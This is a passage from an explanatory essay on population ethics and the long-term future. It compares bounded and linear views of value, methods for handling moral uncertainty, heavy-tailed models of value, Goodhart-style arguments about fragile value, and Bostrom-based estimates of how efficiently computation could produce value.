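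Some views fall between linear and bounded ones: value grows ever more slowly, but without limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill set them aside as less plausible and fussier than bounded views, but such views can still be fairly easygoing. Suppose the value of humanity's contribution is the logarithm of one plus the number of star systems it puts to the best use. Putting a single average galaxy to the best use would then achieve about 53 per cent of the possible value. A civilisation that used all 10^22 stars at a millionth of the best efficiency would achieve about 73 per cent. Common-sense utopia, however, would achieve only about 1 per cent, so this view does little to support the belief that such a world is nearly as good as possible.

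### A limit on the value of the whole universe

The natural way to avoid these gambles is to hold that value has an upper limit, and the simplest limit applies to the universe as a whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a limit changes almost nothing in practice. On leading cosmological theories, the part of the universe we can observe is tiny compared with the whole, which may be infinite. Vast numbers of alien civilisations then very likely exist, and anything humanity does adds a minute amount to an enormous total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so across the range humanity can affect, total value still rises almost in proportion to the amount of good added.

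For example, suppose the gap between the universe's value and the limit halves each time the total amount of good doubles. If the rest of the universe contains a million times as much good as humanity could ever add, the last galaxy humans settle adds almost as much value as the first. The view is then nearly linear over the range humans can affect, so in practice it is as fussy as any other linear view.

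This argument depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose instead that each additional common-sense utopia closes half the remaining gap to the maximum possible value, however much good already exists. Even if aliens have closed nearly all of the gap, humanity's first utopia closes half of what is left. On this curve, common-sense utopia therefore captures half the value humanity could ever add, no matter how large the universe is.

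But by the same rule, each equal amount of net bad doubles the gap. If humanity produced a hundred such amounts, it would do about 10^30 times as much harm as the most good it could do. Even a one-in-10^30 chance of that future would make extinction better than a future otherwise certain to be the best possible. Few people who want a limit on value would accept this.

### A limit on the difference humanity makes

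The other option is to limit the value of the difference that humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to one of many bubbles rising from the ocean floor. On these views, only what happens inside that bubble counts. The limit also has to be low, or the view will again be linear in practice. If humanity needed a trillion galaxies to get halfway to the limit, value would grow almost in proportion to resources across the 20 billion galaxies within reach.

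If value has a low upper limit, quantity can make up for inefficiency. Suppose the good in one common-sense utopia is one unit, and x units are worth x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. One utopia is then worth 0.5 and nine are worth 0.9. If people settled all 10^22 stars but used them so poorly that each yielded only 10^-20 units, the total would be 100 units, worth 0.99. On a linear view, the same future would achieve at most 10^-20 of the possible value, a fraction as small as those Tyler John considers.

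The total is also a hundred units if one star system in every 10^20 becomes a common-sense utopia and the rest go to waste. So even if value is extremely concentrated in a small part of what people want, as John believes, a future that followed their wants could still be nearly as good as possible.

Some views with an upper limit lack this feature. On MacAskill's theory of variety, described above, each type of experience has its own limit, so more copies of familiar lives cannot make up for missing types.

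### Totalling goods and bads separately

So far the future has contained nothing bad. Real futures will probably contain some suffering, and its effect on a bounded view depends on when the limit applies. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two methods. Let g be the amount of good and b the amount of bad, measured so that one unit of each would cancel out on a linear view, and let v be a curve that passes through zero and has an upper limit. The value of the future is then

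- with separate totals, v(g) + v(−b);
- with joint totals, v(g − b).

In their example, humanity can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 units of good and none of bad. The second option is worth v(5) under both methods. The first is worth v(10) + v(−1) with separate totals and v(9) with joint totals. The table shows the results if v is the curve used above for goods and its mirror image for bads.

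| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Separate totals | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Joint totals | 0.90 | 0.83 |

If goods and bads are totalled separately, the single unit of bad lowers the larger future's value by far more than the five extra units of good raise it, because the goods are already close to their limit and the bads are still far from theirs. If they are totalled together, the unit of bad cancels only one unit of good, so the larger future is better.

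This difference is very large at cosmic scale. Suppose that common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the limit on goods, and that bads count symmetrically. A civilisation that fills 10^22 stars and turns one part in 10^22 to bad ends produces one star system's worth of bads, which is enough to get at least halfway to the limit on disvalue. Even if its goods are worth almost 1, the total is below 0.5 and the future is not mostly great. As a share of today's global wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, one part in 10^22 is about four millionths of a cent. Any realistic source of suffering, including threats that somebody carries out, could easily exceed that fraction. A view with separate totals is therefore fussy too, although on this view a mostly great future requires the near-absence of bads rather than the best use of resources.

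The problem gets worse if bads matter more than goods. In his introduction to *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) estimates that someone uncertain between moral views should give bads such as suffering about four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. At a weight of ten, a tenth of a star system's worth of bads, or less, would be enough to stop a future from being mostly great.

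There may be no limit on disvalue. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such a limit implausible, because in a world close to it, adding any amount of suffering along with a little extra happiness would be an improvement. But suppose there is no limit, and that on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, each star system's worth of bads subtracts 1. Then ten such systems among 10^22 would bring the total to about −9.

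Setting the limit on bads much lower than the limit on goods to avoid this problem would have a consequence that Moorhouse and MacAskill reasonably reject. If we kept adding a mixture of many bads and a few goods to an empty world, the world would first get worse and then, once the bads had reached their limit, start to get better.

A more promising reply is that the method of separate totals is badly defined. In the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary, a reader, OscarD, objected that it is hard to say whether the items to total should be moments, whole lives, galaxies or something else. The choice greatly affects how fussy the view is. If the items are moments, every headache in a happy life goes into the total of bads, and a mostly-great future has to be almost free of headaches. If the items are whole lives, the headaches only make some good lives slightly less good. If the items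 are galaxies, a galaxy can contain many miserable lives and still count only as a good. So the figure of one part in 10^22 is much less alarming if only large things can count as bads, but this also makes it easier to overlook serious suffering.

### Totalling goods and bads together

If goods and bads are totalled together and the limit on value is low, the view is easygoing. A civilisation that used 60 per cent of its 10^22 stars for goods and 40 per cent for equally intense bads would still have a surplus of 2 × 10^21 star systems' worth of good, so its value would be almost 1. Some people will think this counts against the view, and Moorhouse and MacAskill raise several further objections.

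If goods and bads are totalled jointly and the limit on value is low, one star system among millions of galaxies can make the difference between a wasted future and a mostly-great one. A future with a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to cancel them out is exactly as good as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star raises its value to 0.5 on the curve above, while adding one star system of equally intense bads instead lowers it to −0.5. On a linear view, one star system can also decide whether such a future is better or worse than extinction, but it changes the value by only a minute part of the scale.

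OscarD proposed a view that avoids this. A population's value would be its average wellbeing multiplied by a function of its size that levels off as the population grows. Adding one happy star system to millions of balanced galaxies hardly changes the average or the size, so the value stays close to zero. MacAskill agreed that this view avoids the tipping problem, and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed its simplest version. He objected that it has to apply only to the difference humanity makes, that it is not separable, and that it probably makes early extinction look very good. OscarD accepted these points and said he favoured the total view overall.

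OscarD's proposal is also less easygoing than joint totals in one way, because a large population can make up for wasted resources but not for mediocre lives. Once the population is large enough, more people add almost no value, and what matters is how well off people are on average. So, as on the average view, a future in which happy humans fill every galaxy could still be far less valuable than one with much better-off engineered minds.

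Another objection applies to every view that limits how much value there can be in the difference humanity makes. Such views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Suppose that the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. A steady plan adds 12 units in either case, for a total of 12 or 22. A variable plan adds 23 units if the rest of the universe is empty and 3 if it isn't, for a total of 23 or 13. The variable plan is better by the principle, because it gives even chances of 13 and 23 rather than 12 and 22. But if the value of adding x units is x/(x + 1), the steady plan is worth 0.92 and the variable plan only 0.85 on average. It is hard to see how the steady plan could be better for the universe,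 though a person who wants to make a difference might choose it.

Bounded views also have trouble with very bad futures. If disvalue has no limit, or a very distant one, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one. For instance, suppose the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. Extinction is then better than a gamble between the two if the chance of the worst future is above about one in 10,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one exception, which is that human extinction might not be preferable if aliens would then settle our part of the universe and probably do worse. If disvalue has a nearby limit, a world close to that limit can get only slightly worse. If the limit applies to the combined total of good and bad, it would then be worth accepting an even chance of any amount of further suffering for an even chance of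 enough happiness to offset the suffering that already exists.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be correct, partly because they make up only a small share of the possible views. The objections to easygoing views are serious, but their small share is weak evidence against them. A classification with five fussy categories and one easygoing category doesn't make the easygoing one improbable. Its plausibility depends on whether its flaws are worse than those of its rivals, and linear views also have a severe flaw. Someone may be more confident that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a 0.001 per cent chance of the best future than that stochastic dominance always holds. That person can reasonably keep a low limit on value.

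### Uncertainty between views

Most people who think about these arguments will remain unsure which view is correct. To illustrate the problem, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views and assigns the following values.

| Future | No limits | Limits above and below | Limit above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
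| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The simplest method is to average each row. Common-sense utopia then has a value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53, and counts as mostly great. This average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views, but nothing in the views themselves supports that assumption. Each view fixes only the ratios between differences in value, so we can multiply all the numbers in any column by 1,000 without changing what that view implies, just as we can give the same temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

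We could instead assume that every view has the same gap between the worst and best feasible futures, or between the worst future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to all three methods because they depend on the size of the universe. In about the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who assumed that the gap between extinction and the best future was the same on every view would then have had to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its previous weight when choosing between benefits of a fixed size. It seems absurd that a view on which scale matters should lose its influence because the universe turned out to be large.

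They prefer two other methods. One scales the views so that the value of outcomes has the same standard deviation on each. On a fussy view most futures have values near zero, so this scaling stretches the view's range and makes the gap in value between extinction and the best future much larger than on a bounded view. The unlimited view then gets more weight than it does under simple averaging, so common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.53.

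The other method compares the views in pairs. The unlimited view and the view with only an upper limit agree about how bads add up, so the worst feasible future should be equally bad on both. With the numbers in the table, this requires multiplying every value in the "no limits" column by 10,000. The two views with an upper limit agree about positive futures, so their columns can stay as they are. The best feasible future then has a total value of 10,002 across the three views, and common-sense utopia has 2.6, about 0.0003 times as much.

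The choice of method also affects what to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 5 per cent chance of eutopia, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The next table applies four of the methods to the numbers above, treating eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. In every row, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1.

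| What the views have in common | Common-sense utopia | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap from worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Gap from worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction, because the view with no lower limit contributes an enormous loss. In the last row, it is about ten times as good as the safe option. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach the same conclusions in their own calculation, and find that equating the spreads makes the safe option only slightly better than the ambitious one.

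They infer that fair ways of combining the views are themselves fussy, at least for choices between futures better than extinction, because more is at stake on the unlimited view. But they also mention a counterargument. Someone who holds an unlimited view and doesn't yet know what the world is like would most want influence in worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps infinitely more. If supporters of the different views could agree in advance on how to divide influence between possible worlds, those who hold the unlimited view would give up most of their influence in our world for more influence in those worlds. Bounded views would then guide most decisions in our world.

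In the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary, Carl Shulman argued that if the future's value is very fragile, any single improvement will still leave it far below the best, so it may be more important to protect futures that would otherwise go nearly perfectly. MacAskill agreed about futures that would go well because people come to hold the right values and act on them. He disagreed about futures that would go well only because the correct moral view is easygoing, since Shulman's comparison would then assume that going from 0 to 100 per cent matters equally on every view, an assumption he called a big mistake.

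These methods determine how much weight each view should have in a decision, so their results shouldn't be read as estimates of how good a future would be. The person in the example still thinks there is a two-thirds chance that common-sense utopia captures 80 per cent of the possible value, even though the combined figure is 0.0003. If the pairwise method is right, the figure means that this person should often act as though the utopia captures very little, because far more is at stake if that is true.

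## Models of how tail shape determines the share captured

On a linear view, the value a civilisation loses by using resources in second-rate ways depends on how much better the best use is than the uses people choose. With a heavy tail, this loss can be enormous or fairly modest. Simple models show which features of a distribution matter most, but they are not evidence about the actual distribution of moral value.

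### A thousand kinds of state

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that people like 1,000 kinds of state and give each kind a thousandth of their resources, and that the value of the whole is the sum of the value of the parts. Rank the kinds from best to worst, and let the value that one unit of resources produces in the k-th best kind be

v(k) = (1000/k)^(1/α),

where α is the tail exponent. This is the power law described earlier, written in terms of ranks. The worst kind has a value of 1, and a fraction k/1000 of the kinds are at least as good as the k-th best. If we plot the logarithm of value against the logarithm of rank, we get a straight line. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance* uses the same plot to check whether policies in education, health and climate change follow a power law.

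If α is 1, a unit of resources produces 1,000 units of value in the best kind, 500 in the second best and 333 in the third. The average over all kinds is about 7.5, so people who spread their resources evenly capture 0.75 per cent of what they would have achieved by putting everything into the best kind. If α is 2, the best kind produces 31.6 units and the average is 1.95, so they capture 6.2 per cent. The table also includes a heavier tail and a case with no tail.

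| Values of the 1,000 kinds | Share captured by an even spread | Part of realised value from the ten best kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 6.2% | 8% |
| Power law, α = 1 | 0.75% | 39% |
| Power law, α = 1/2 | 0.16% | 94% |

The last two columns measure different things. When α is 2, the value people actually get is spread across many kinds, and it takes the best 262 to reach half of it, yet the society still misses 94 per cent of what was possible. Conversely, a society that put 95 per cent of its resources into the best kind would get nearly all its value from that kind and lose very little of what was possible.

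In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Magnus Vinding warns against confusing a heavy tail with extreme concentration. He is writing about future suffering, which some people expect to come mostly from a few very bad scenarios. He points out that the top 1 per cent of earners in the United States received only about 6 per cent of all income in 2019, and that it took the top 20 per cent to reach half. Even when a distribution is more concentrated, the top group can have many members. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, only 0.27 per cent of the vocabulary makes up half of all the text, but that is still 135 words, and 135 sources of suffering would be a large number.

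Vinding's warning also applies to John's hypothesis, since value could have a heavy tail and still come from many different sources. But the share captured can be small even when realised value is spread widely.

The share captured depends on the number of kinds as well as the exponent. With a million kinds instead of a thousand, an even spread captures 0.2 per cent if α is 2 and about 0.0014 per cent if α is 1. With a thousand kinds and an α of 10, it captures 56 per cent, so the future is mostly great even though the values still follow a power law.

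Spreading resources evenly over a thousand kinds of use captures at least 0.1 per cent of the attainable value, however heavy the tail, because the best kind gets a thousandth of the resources and no kind has negative value. The share can therefore be as small as 10^-20 only if people give the best kind at most one part in 10^20 of their resources.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, gives a precise version of the claim that the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. It considers all likely future uses except the harmful ones and those at least 90 per cent as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. The claim is true if these remaining uses are, on average, less than a thousandth as efficient as the uses within 10 per cent of the very best. In the example with α equal to 1, the remaining kinds average about 6 and the best is worth 1,000,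 so the claim is false. With a million kinds and the same exponent, the remaining kinds average about 7 and the best is worth a million, so the claim is true. The paper therefore argues that a heavy tail is not enough to establish the claim, and it remains agnostic about whether the claim is true.

According to the same paper, the real distribution probably has extra weight at both ends, because some people will try to do as much good as possible and a much smaller number may try to do as much harm as possible. Even small groups of either sort could matter more than the shape of the tail. If α is 1 and people trying to do good direct 5 per cent of all resources to the best kind, the share captured rises from 0.75 to 5.7 per cent. If instead 1 per cent of resources goes to something as bad as the best kind is good, the total falls to about −0.3 per cent, which is worse than extinction.

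### Value as a product of factors

The heavy tail in the thousand-kinds example is an assumption. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such a tail could arise because a very good future has to succeed on many separate issues at once. In a toy version of their product model, the factors are independent and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

One low score is enough to make the product low. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which have an average of 0.78 but a product of only about 0.02.

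A score near zero could come from an error that nobody at the time would find alarming. Suppose, to adapt another of their examples, that future people count each year as 2 per cent less important than the one before, although all years are equally important. These people would accept a benefit next year in return for a loss half as large in every year from year 200 to year one million. By their count the loss is smaller than the gain, but it is actually about 500,000 times larger.

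With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5 and the average product is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future in this model, although elsewhere they define the best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, where the value is about 0.64.

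Whether the model is fussy depends on the percentile chosen. With the 99.99th percentile, a future is mostly great if its product is above 0.32, which requires scores of about 0.8 on all five factors. About 0.6 per cent of futures qualify, which is below the example threshold of 1 per cent, so the model is fussy. With the 99.9th percentile, about 1.6 per cent of futures are mostly great, so the model narrowly fails to be fussy.

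The average product shrinks very quickly as factors are added. With 66 factors it is about 10^-20, as small as the fractions John considers. But this compares the average future with one that scores 1 on every factor, which is far better than any future likely enough to count as feasible. The best feasible future, taken as the one at the 99.99th percentile, has a value of only about 5 × 10^-18, and the average value is about 0.3 per cent of that. The average is also misleading, because nearly all of it comes from extremely rare futures. The median future has less than 10^-11 of the value of the best feasible one.

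Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the model with individual wealth. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a product of many independent factors is often roughly log-normal. This could explain why people who do well on every factor that contributes to wealth are hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. They also suggest that someone whose life is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to people with the best lives.

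The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise about population ethics and the use of space. If all five factors always had the same score, 13 per cent of futures would have a value above 0.5, and the average value would be 0.17 rather than 0.03. Factors could also be negatively correlated, for instance if protecting autonomy meant tolerating more suffering. Mostly-great futures would then be even rarer than under independence.

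The result also depends on each factor being as likely to be close to 0 as close to 1. If every factor were between 0.8 and 1 instead, the product of five would average 0.59, and most futures would be mostly great. The model therefore shows how moderate failures on several issues combine into a large loss, but it assumes that such failures are common.

Another objection is that real futures can be worse than extinction, whereas a product of positive numbers is never negative. A more sensible version lets one factor be negative, such as the average quality of experience, while the others measure things like the number of minds and how long they last. If every factor could range from −1 to 1, two moral disasters would multiply to make something good. If average quality is equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all futures are worse than extinction and the average value is zero.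 Size by itself then has no expected benefit, because a larger civilisation makes good futures better and bad futures worse.

### Why extremes come apart

In these models, people miss the best use of resources because they ignore it or make unrelated mistakes. But people may also miss it while aiming at something closely related to value. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains why this is common. For example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. Yet Lewis notes that many thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the league.

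If we plot two correlated quantities against each other, the points usually form a tilted ellipse. The point furthest to the right has the most of the first quantity, but it is usually not the highest point, because the second quantity generally has several causes. For example, the tallest man in a country is probably fairly ordinary in coordination, speed and motivation. Among the much larger number of men who are merely very tall, a few are also exceptional in these other ways, and they become the best basketball players.

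This happens with light tails as well as heavy ones, but the size of the loss differs greatly. Suppose a civilisation chooses among a million options by how much pleasure each produces, and pleasure has a correlation of 0.9 with true value. If both follow bell curves, the option with the most pleasure is about 4.9 standard deviations above average in pleasure and about 4.4 above average in value. The most valuable option is about 4.9 standard deviations above average in value, so choosing by pleasure achieves roughly 90 per cent of the possible improvement over an average option.

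Now suppose the same bell curves describe the logarithms of pleasure and value, and each standard deviation is a factor of ten. The gap of half a standard deviation makes the best option about three times as valuable as the one people choose, so they typically capture a third of the possible value. If each standard deviation is a factor of a thousand, they typically capture only 3 or 4 per cent. The correlation is the same in every case, so a strong correlation between people's aims and value does not determine how much value they will lose.

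### Fragile value and optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, argues that human value is fragile. He thinks it has several dimensions and that losing even one could make the future worthless. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses some of Yudkowsky's examples. Without a dislike of boredom, a civilisation might replay a single highly optimised experience forever. If people no longer cared about contact with reality, they might spend their lives in machines that simulated good experiences. A future could even have all the outward signs of flourishing but nobody conscious to enjoy it.

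The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise for it. Suppose an agent's goal differs slightly from true value but correlates well with it among familiar options. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger set of options, where the correlation may disappear. If it does, the fact that an option is the best possible by the agent's standard is no evidence of its true value. We should then expect that option to be about as valuable as a random arrangement of matter, which is almost worthless.

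Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. The bell curve example shows that an imperfect correlation alone is not enough.

The conclusion does follow in some cases, however. Suppose that the agent's measure equals true value plus an independent error. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a light one, the option with the highest score almost certainly has an enormous error, and its true value is probably about average. If true value has the heavy tail instead, the option with the highest score is almost certainly one of the best. A heavy tail in value therefore makes additive errors less dangerous, but it increases the value lost when errors multiply value, as they did when the bell curves described logarithms.

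Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, objects that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special. She argues that we could equally call human faces fragile, because a picture without a nose no longer looks like a normal face, but machine-learning systems that imitate photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. Fragility in some directions is therefore not enough for Yudkowsky's conclusion. He also needs real agents to be likely to go wrong in those directions.

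Carlsmith then applies the argument to differences between humans. Several of his friends have no objection to repeating the best experience forever or to living in experience machines. If Yudkowsky is right that such futures are worthless, and these friends would keep their views after reflection, then from Yudkowsky's perspective they are no better than a machine that fills the universe with paper clips. Carlsmith disagrees that a universe full of bliss is worthless, and strongly prefers it to one full of paper clips. But he sees nothing in the general argument that limits it to AI.

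He borrows an analogy from the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share track through San Francisco and Oakland and then diverge to opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of individual rights agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, partly because they developed their theories to fit the same everyday judgements. When they extend those theories to situations far from everyday life, they arrive at completely different ideals.

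The same could happen among hedonists who disagree about how to measure pleasure. Carlsmith credits Carl Shulman with a version in which classical utilitarians split into groups that want "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2".

John, commenting as tylermjohn, similarly suggests that even if scientists found a natural unit of pleasure, people could disagree about how value increases with the number of units. One hedonist might value a mind with three units three times as much as a mind with one, while another might value it a hundred times as much.

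Suppose the same resources can support either a million minds with one unit of pleasure each or a single mind with ten units. For the first hedonist, the million minds are worth 1,000,000 and the single mind is worth 10. If, for the other hedonist, the value of a mind increases tenfold with each additional unit of pleasure, the million minds are still worth 1,000,000, but the single mind is worth a billion. The first hedonist therefore chooses the million minds and thinks the single mind captures only a hundred-thousandth of the possible value. The other chooses the single mind and thinks the million minds capture only a thousandth.

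This result requires the two hedonists to disagree greatly about intense pleasure, even though they agree completely about mild pleasure. If the second hedonist valued a mind with x units at x^1.1, the single mind would be worth only 12.6. Both would then choose the million minds, and neither would lose anything. So a difference in values can be harmless or disastrous depending on how fast it grows as cases become less familiar, and neither Carlsmith nor John has measured that rate.

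Carlsmith argues that, if nothing limits the argument, a person who trusts nobody with slightly different values should also distrust their own future self, whose values might change after reading a book or falling in love. He presents this as a reason to question its assumptions. John, by contrast, admits he worries about changes in his own values. He wonders whether the best thing he could do is have himself frozen now, in the hope that someone will later upload his brain and lock in its values, though he is not eager to make that sacrifice.

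The argument also depends on one agent gaining control of everything and reshaping it to maximise a single goal. Carlsmith notes that people have never had identical values and have relied on checks and balances so that nobody has to find out what others would do with absolute power. If many people with different aims share the resources, each gets at least some of what they value. The loss then depends on how they divide and trade those resources, as well as how much their values differ.

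### Uncertainty about the tail

Nobody knows how value-efficiency varies, so one approach is to average over the possible distributions. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, discussed earlier, is that doubt about the tail makes this average heavy-tailed. They compare it with the economist Martin Weitzman's work on catastrophic climate change. The average can be heavy-tailed even if every candidate distribution is a bell curve. When the width of the curve is unknown, nearly all the extreme values in the average come from the widest curves, and for some ways of assigning probabilities to the width, the average has a power-law tail.

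Suppose we think the values of the thousand kinds are equally likely to be evenly spaced or to follow a power law with α equal to 1. An even spread of resources captures 50 per cent in the first case and 0.75 per cent in the second, so the expected share is about 25 per cent. This is over thirty times larger than it would be if the power law were certain, even though the average distribution has a heavy tail.

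A different calculation averages the values before taking the ratio. It divides the expected value of an even spread by the expected value of putting everything into the best kind. The result depends on how we compare units of value between the two possibilities.

| What the two possibilities have in common | Expected value of an even spread | Expected value of the best use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
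| Value of the best kind | 0.25 | 1 | 25% |
| Value of the average kind | 1 | 68 | 1.5% |
| Units as first given | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |

If we set the value of the best kind to 1 in both cases, we get the expected share again. If we instead set the average kind to 1, the best kind is worth 2 when values are evenly spaced and about 134 under the power law, so the power law dominates the calculation. It dominates even more in the units of the original example, where evenly spaced values run from 0 to 1 and the power law reaches 1,000.

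The appropriate calculation depends partly on what we are unsure about. Someone who is certain that only pleasure matters, but doesn't know how much pleasure a computer could produce, can measure both possibilities against a familiar experience, such as a good meal. This fixes the units, so a ratio such as 1.5 per cent correctly shows that most of the expected value lies in the case where the best use is extraordinarily good. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true has no such common unit, and faces the problem, described earlier, of comparing theories.

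*Beyond Existential Risk* makes a related objection to letting the most extreme possibilities dominate. Suppose we take seriously one view on which the best use is ten times as good as the average of the bottom 90 per cent of uses, and another on which it is a thousand times as good. With some choices of units, the second view dominates even if it is less likely. But then we should also consider views on which the best use is a hundred thousand or ten billion times as good. If each view is a tenth as likely as the one before but makes the best use a hundred times better, it contributes ten times as much to the expected value, so the series has no finite sum.

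Such a calculation resembles the St Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payoff that few people would pay much to play. The paper concludes that these choices of units probably give too much weight to views with an extreme upside. A physical limit on the value a unit of resources can produce would keep the sum finite, but the answer would then depend mostly on that limit and on the probability of views close to it.

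### Searching for better states

The models so far assume that people have a fixed list of options and a fixed way of dividing resources among them. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg, in remarks that John reposted, is more hopeful about a civilisation that keeps looking for new options. He doesn't think that falling short of the maximum is necessarily a disaster, since the search may keep finding greater values. If people sample new values at a constant rate and the values follow a power law, he estimates that the highest value found will grow roughly linearly with time.

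The exact rate depends on the exponent, α. When α is above 1, the expected value of the best of n independent draws grows in proportion to n^(1/α) once n is large. If α is 2, searching a hundred times as many options makes the best discovery about ten times as good. Growth is close to linear only when α is close to 1, so Sandberg's estimate fits that case best. With a bell curve, searching more options helps much less. Going from a hundred options to a million raises the expected best from about 2.5 to 4.9 standard deviations above the average.

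Even a partial search can greatly increase the share captured. Suppose people in the thousand-kinds example try 100 kinds at random, then put all their resources into the best one. If α is 1, they capture on average about 26 per cent of the possible value, compared with 0.75 per cent if they spread their resources evenly. If α is 2, they capture about 45 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent. People achieve these gains only if they can recognise the best option and are willing to abandon the others for it.

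The gains also depend on how many of the options people search. If there are 10^20 kinds and people try a million of them, the best of those will probably rank around 10^14 from the top. It will be vastly better than a typical kind, but will capture only about 10^-14 of the possible value if α is 1, and 10^-7 if α is 2. A civilisation could therefore keep discovering better ways to live for a very long time and still be far from the best.

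Sandberg also suspects that some discoveries will be new kinds of value rather than more of the familiar ones. Life made some kinds of value possible, and consciousness and culture later added others. He thinks it plausible that some future kinds will be better than any amount of the present ones. If he is right, the share captured could stay close to zero through a long period of steady improvement and then rise suddenly when people discover one of these better kinds.

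## Physical and biological estimates of the most efficient sources of value

Physics and biology provide some estimates of how much better the best uses of resources could be than ordinary ones. John relies on one of these, writing that by Bostrom's calculation, ideal computers could use matter about 10^20 times as efficiently as brains do for whatever they compute. If a gap of that size separated what people want from what is best, that alone would explain how the future could capture as little as 10^-20 of the possible value.

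### Where the figure of 10^20 comes from

The number most likely comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), which estimates how many years of human life the reachable part of the universe could support. Its lower bounds are 10^34 years for biological people and 10^54 subjective years for emulations (human minds running on computers), a ratio of 10^20.

For biological people, he assumes that one star in a thousand has a habitable planet, which supports a population of one billion for a billion years. For emulations, he assumes that computers use the energy of every star for an average of five billion years. He uses the futurist Robert Bradbury's estimate that one star could power 10^42 operations per second, and he assumes that a human brain performs 10^17. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury 1999) describes enormous computers, made of microscopic parts, that surround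 a star in shells. The table shows what these assumptions imply for an average star, if it is as bright as the Sun.

| Per star | Biological people | Emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at once | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| Total years of life | 10^15 | 5 × 10^34 |
| Power used by each brain or emulation | 20 watts | 40 watts |

Almost the whole factor of 10^20 comes from how much of the star's energy people use, not from how efficiently they use it. The million people use about 20 million watts for their brains, while the Sun gives off 4 × 10^26 watts. The computers use all of the star's output, but each emulation needs twice as much power as a human brain. Bostrom's calculation therefore compares a sparse settlement of a few planets with computers around every star. It doesn't show that a computer could do 10^20 times as much as a brain with the same resources, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it could.

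The assumption about the brain is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the brain passes information between its parts at between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 steps per second. These steps are not the same as Bostrom's operations, so the figures can't simply replace his. But if a brain needed only 10^15 operations per second, the same computers could run a hundred times as many minds.

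### Gains from the same energy or matter

Computers could still outperform brains by a large margin, because people need bodies and food as well as brains. A human body uses about 100 watts, and crops turn at most a few per cent of sunlight into food, so each person needs several thousand watts of sunlight. This is around a hundred times as much power as one of Bostrom's emulations uses.

Better computers could increase the gap. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, which is called the Landauer limit. A brain that performs 10^17 operations per second on 20 watts uses 2 × 10^-16 joules per operation. If every operation erases at least one bit, a computer at room temperature could be at most about 70,000 times as energy-efficient as the brain. Even this figure is optimistic. The forum post *Brain Efficiency* explains that the Landauer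 limit applies only to a computer that is infinitely slow or makes errors half the time.

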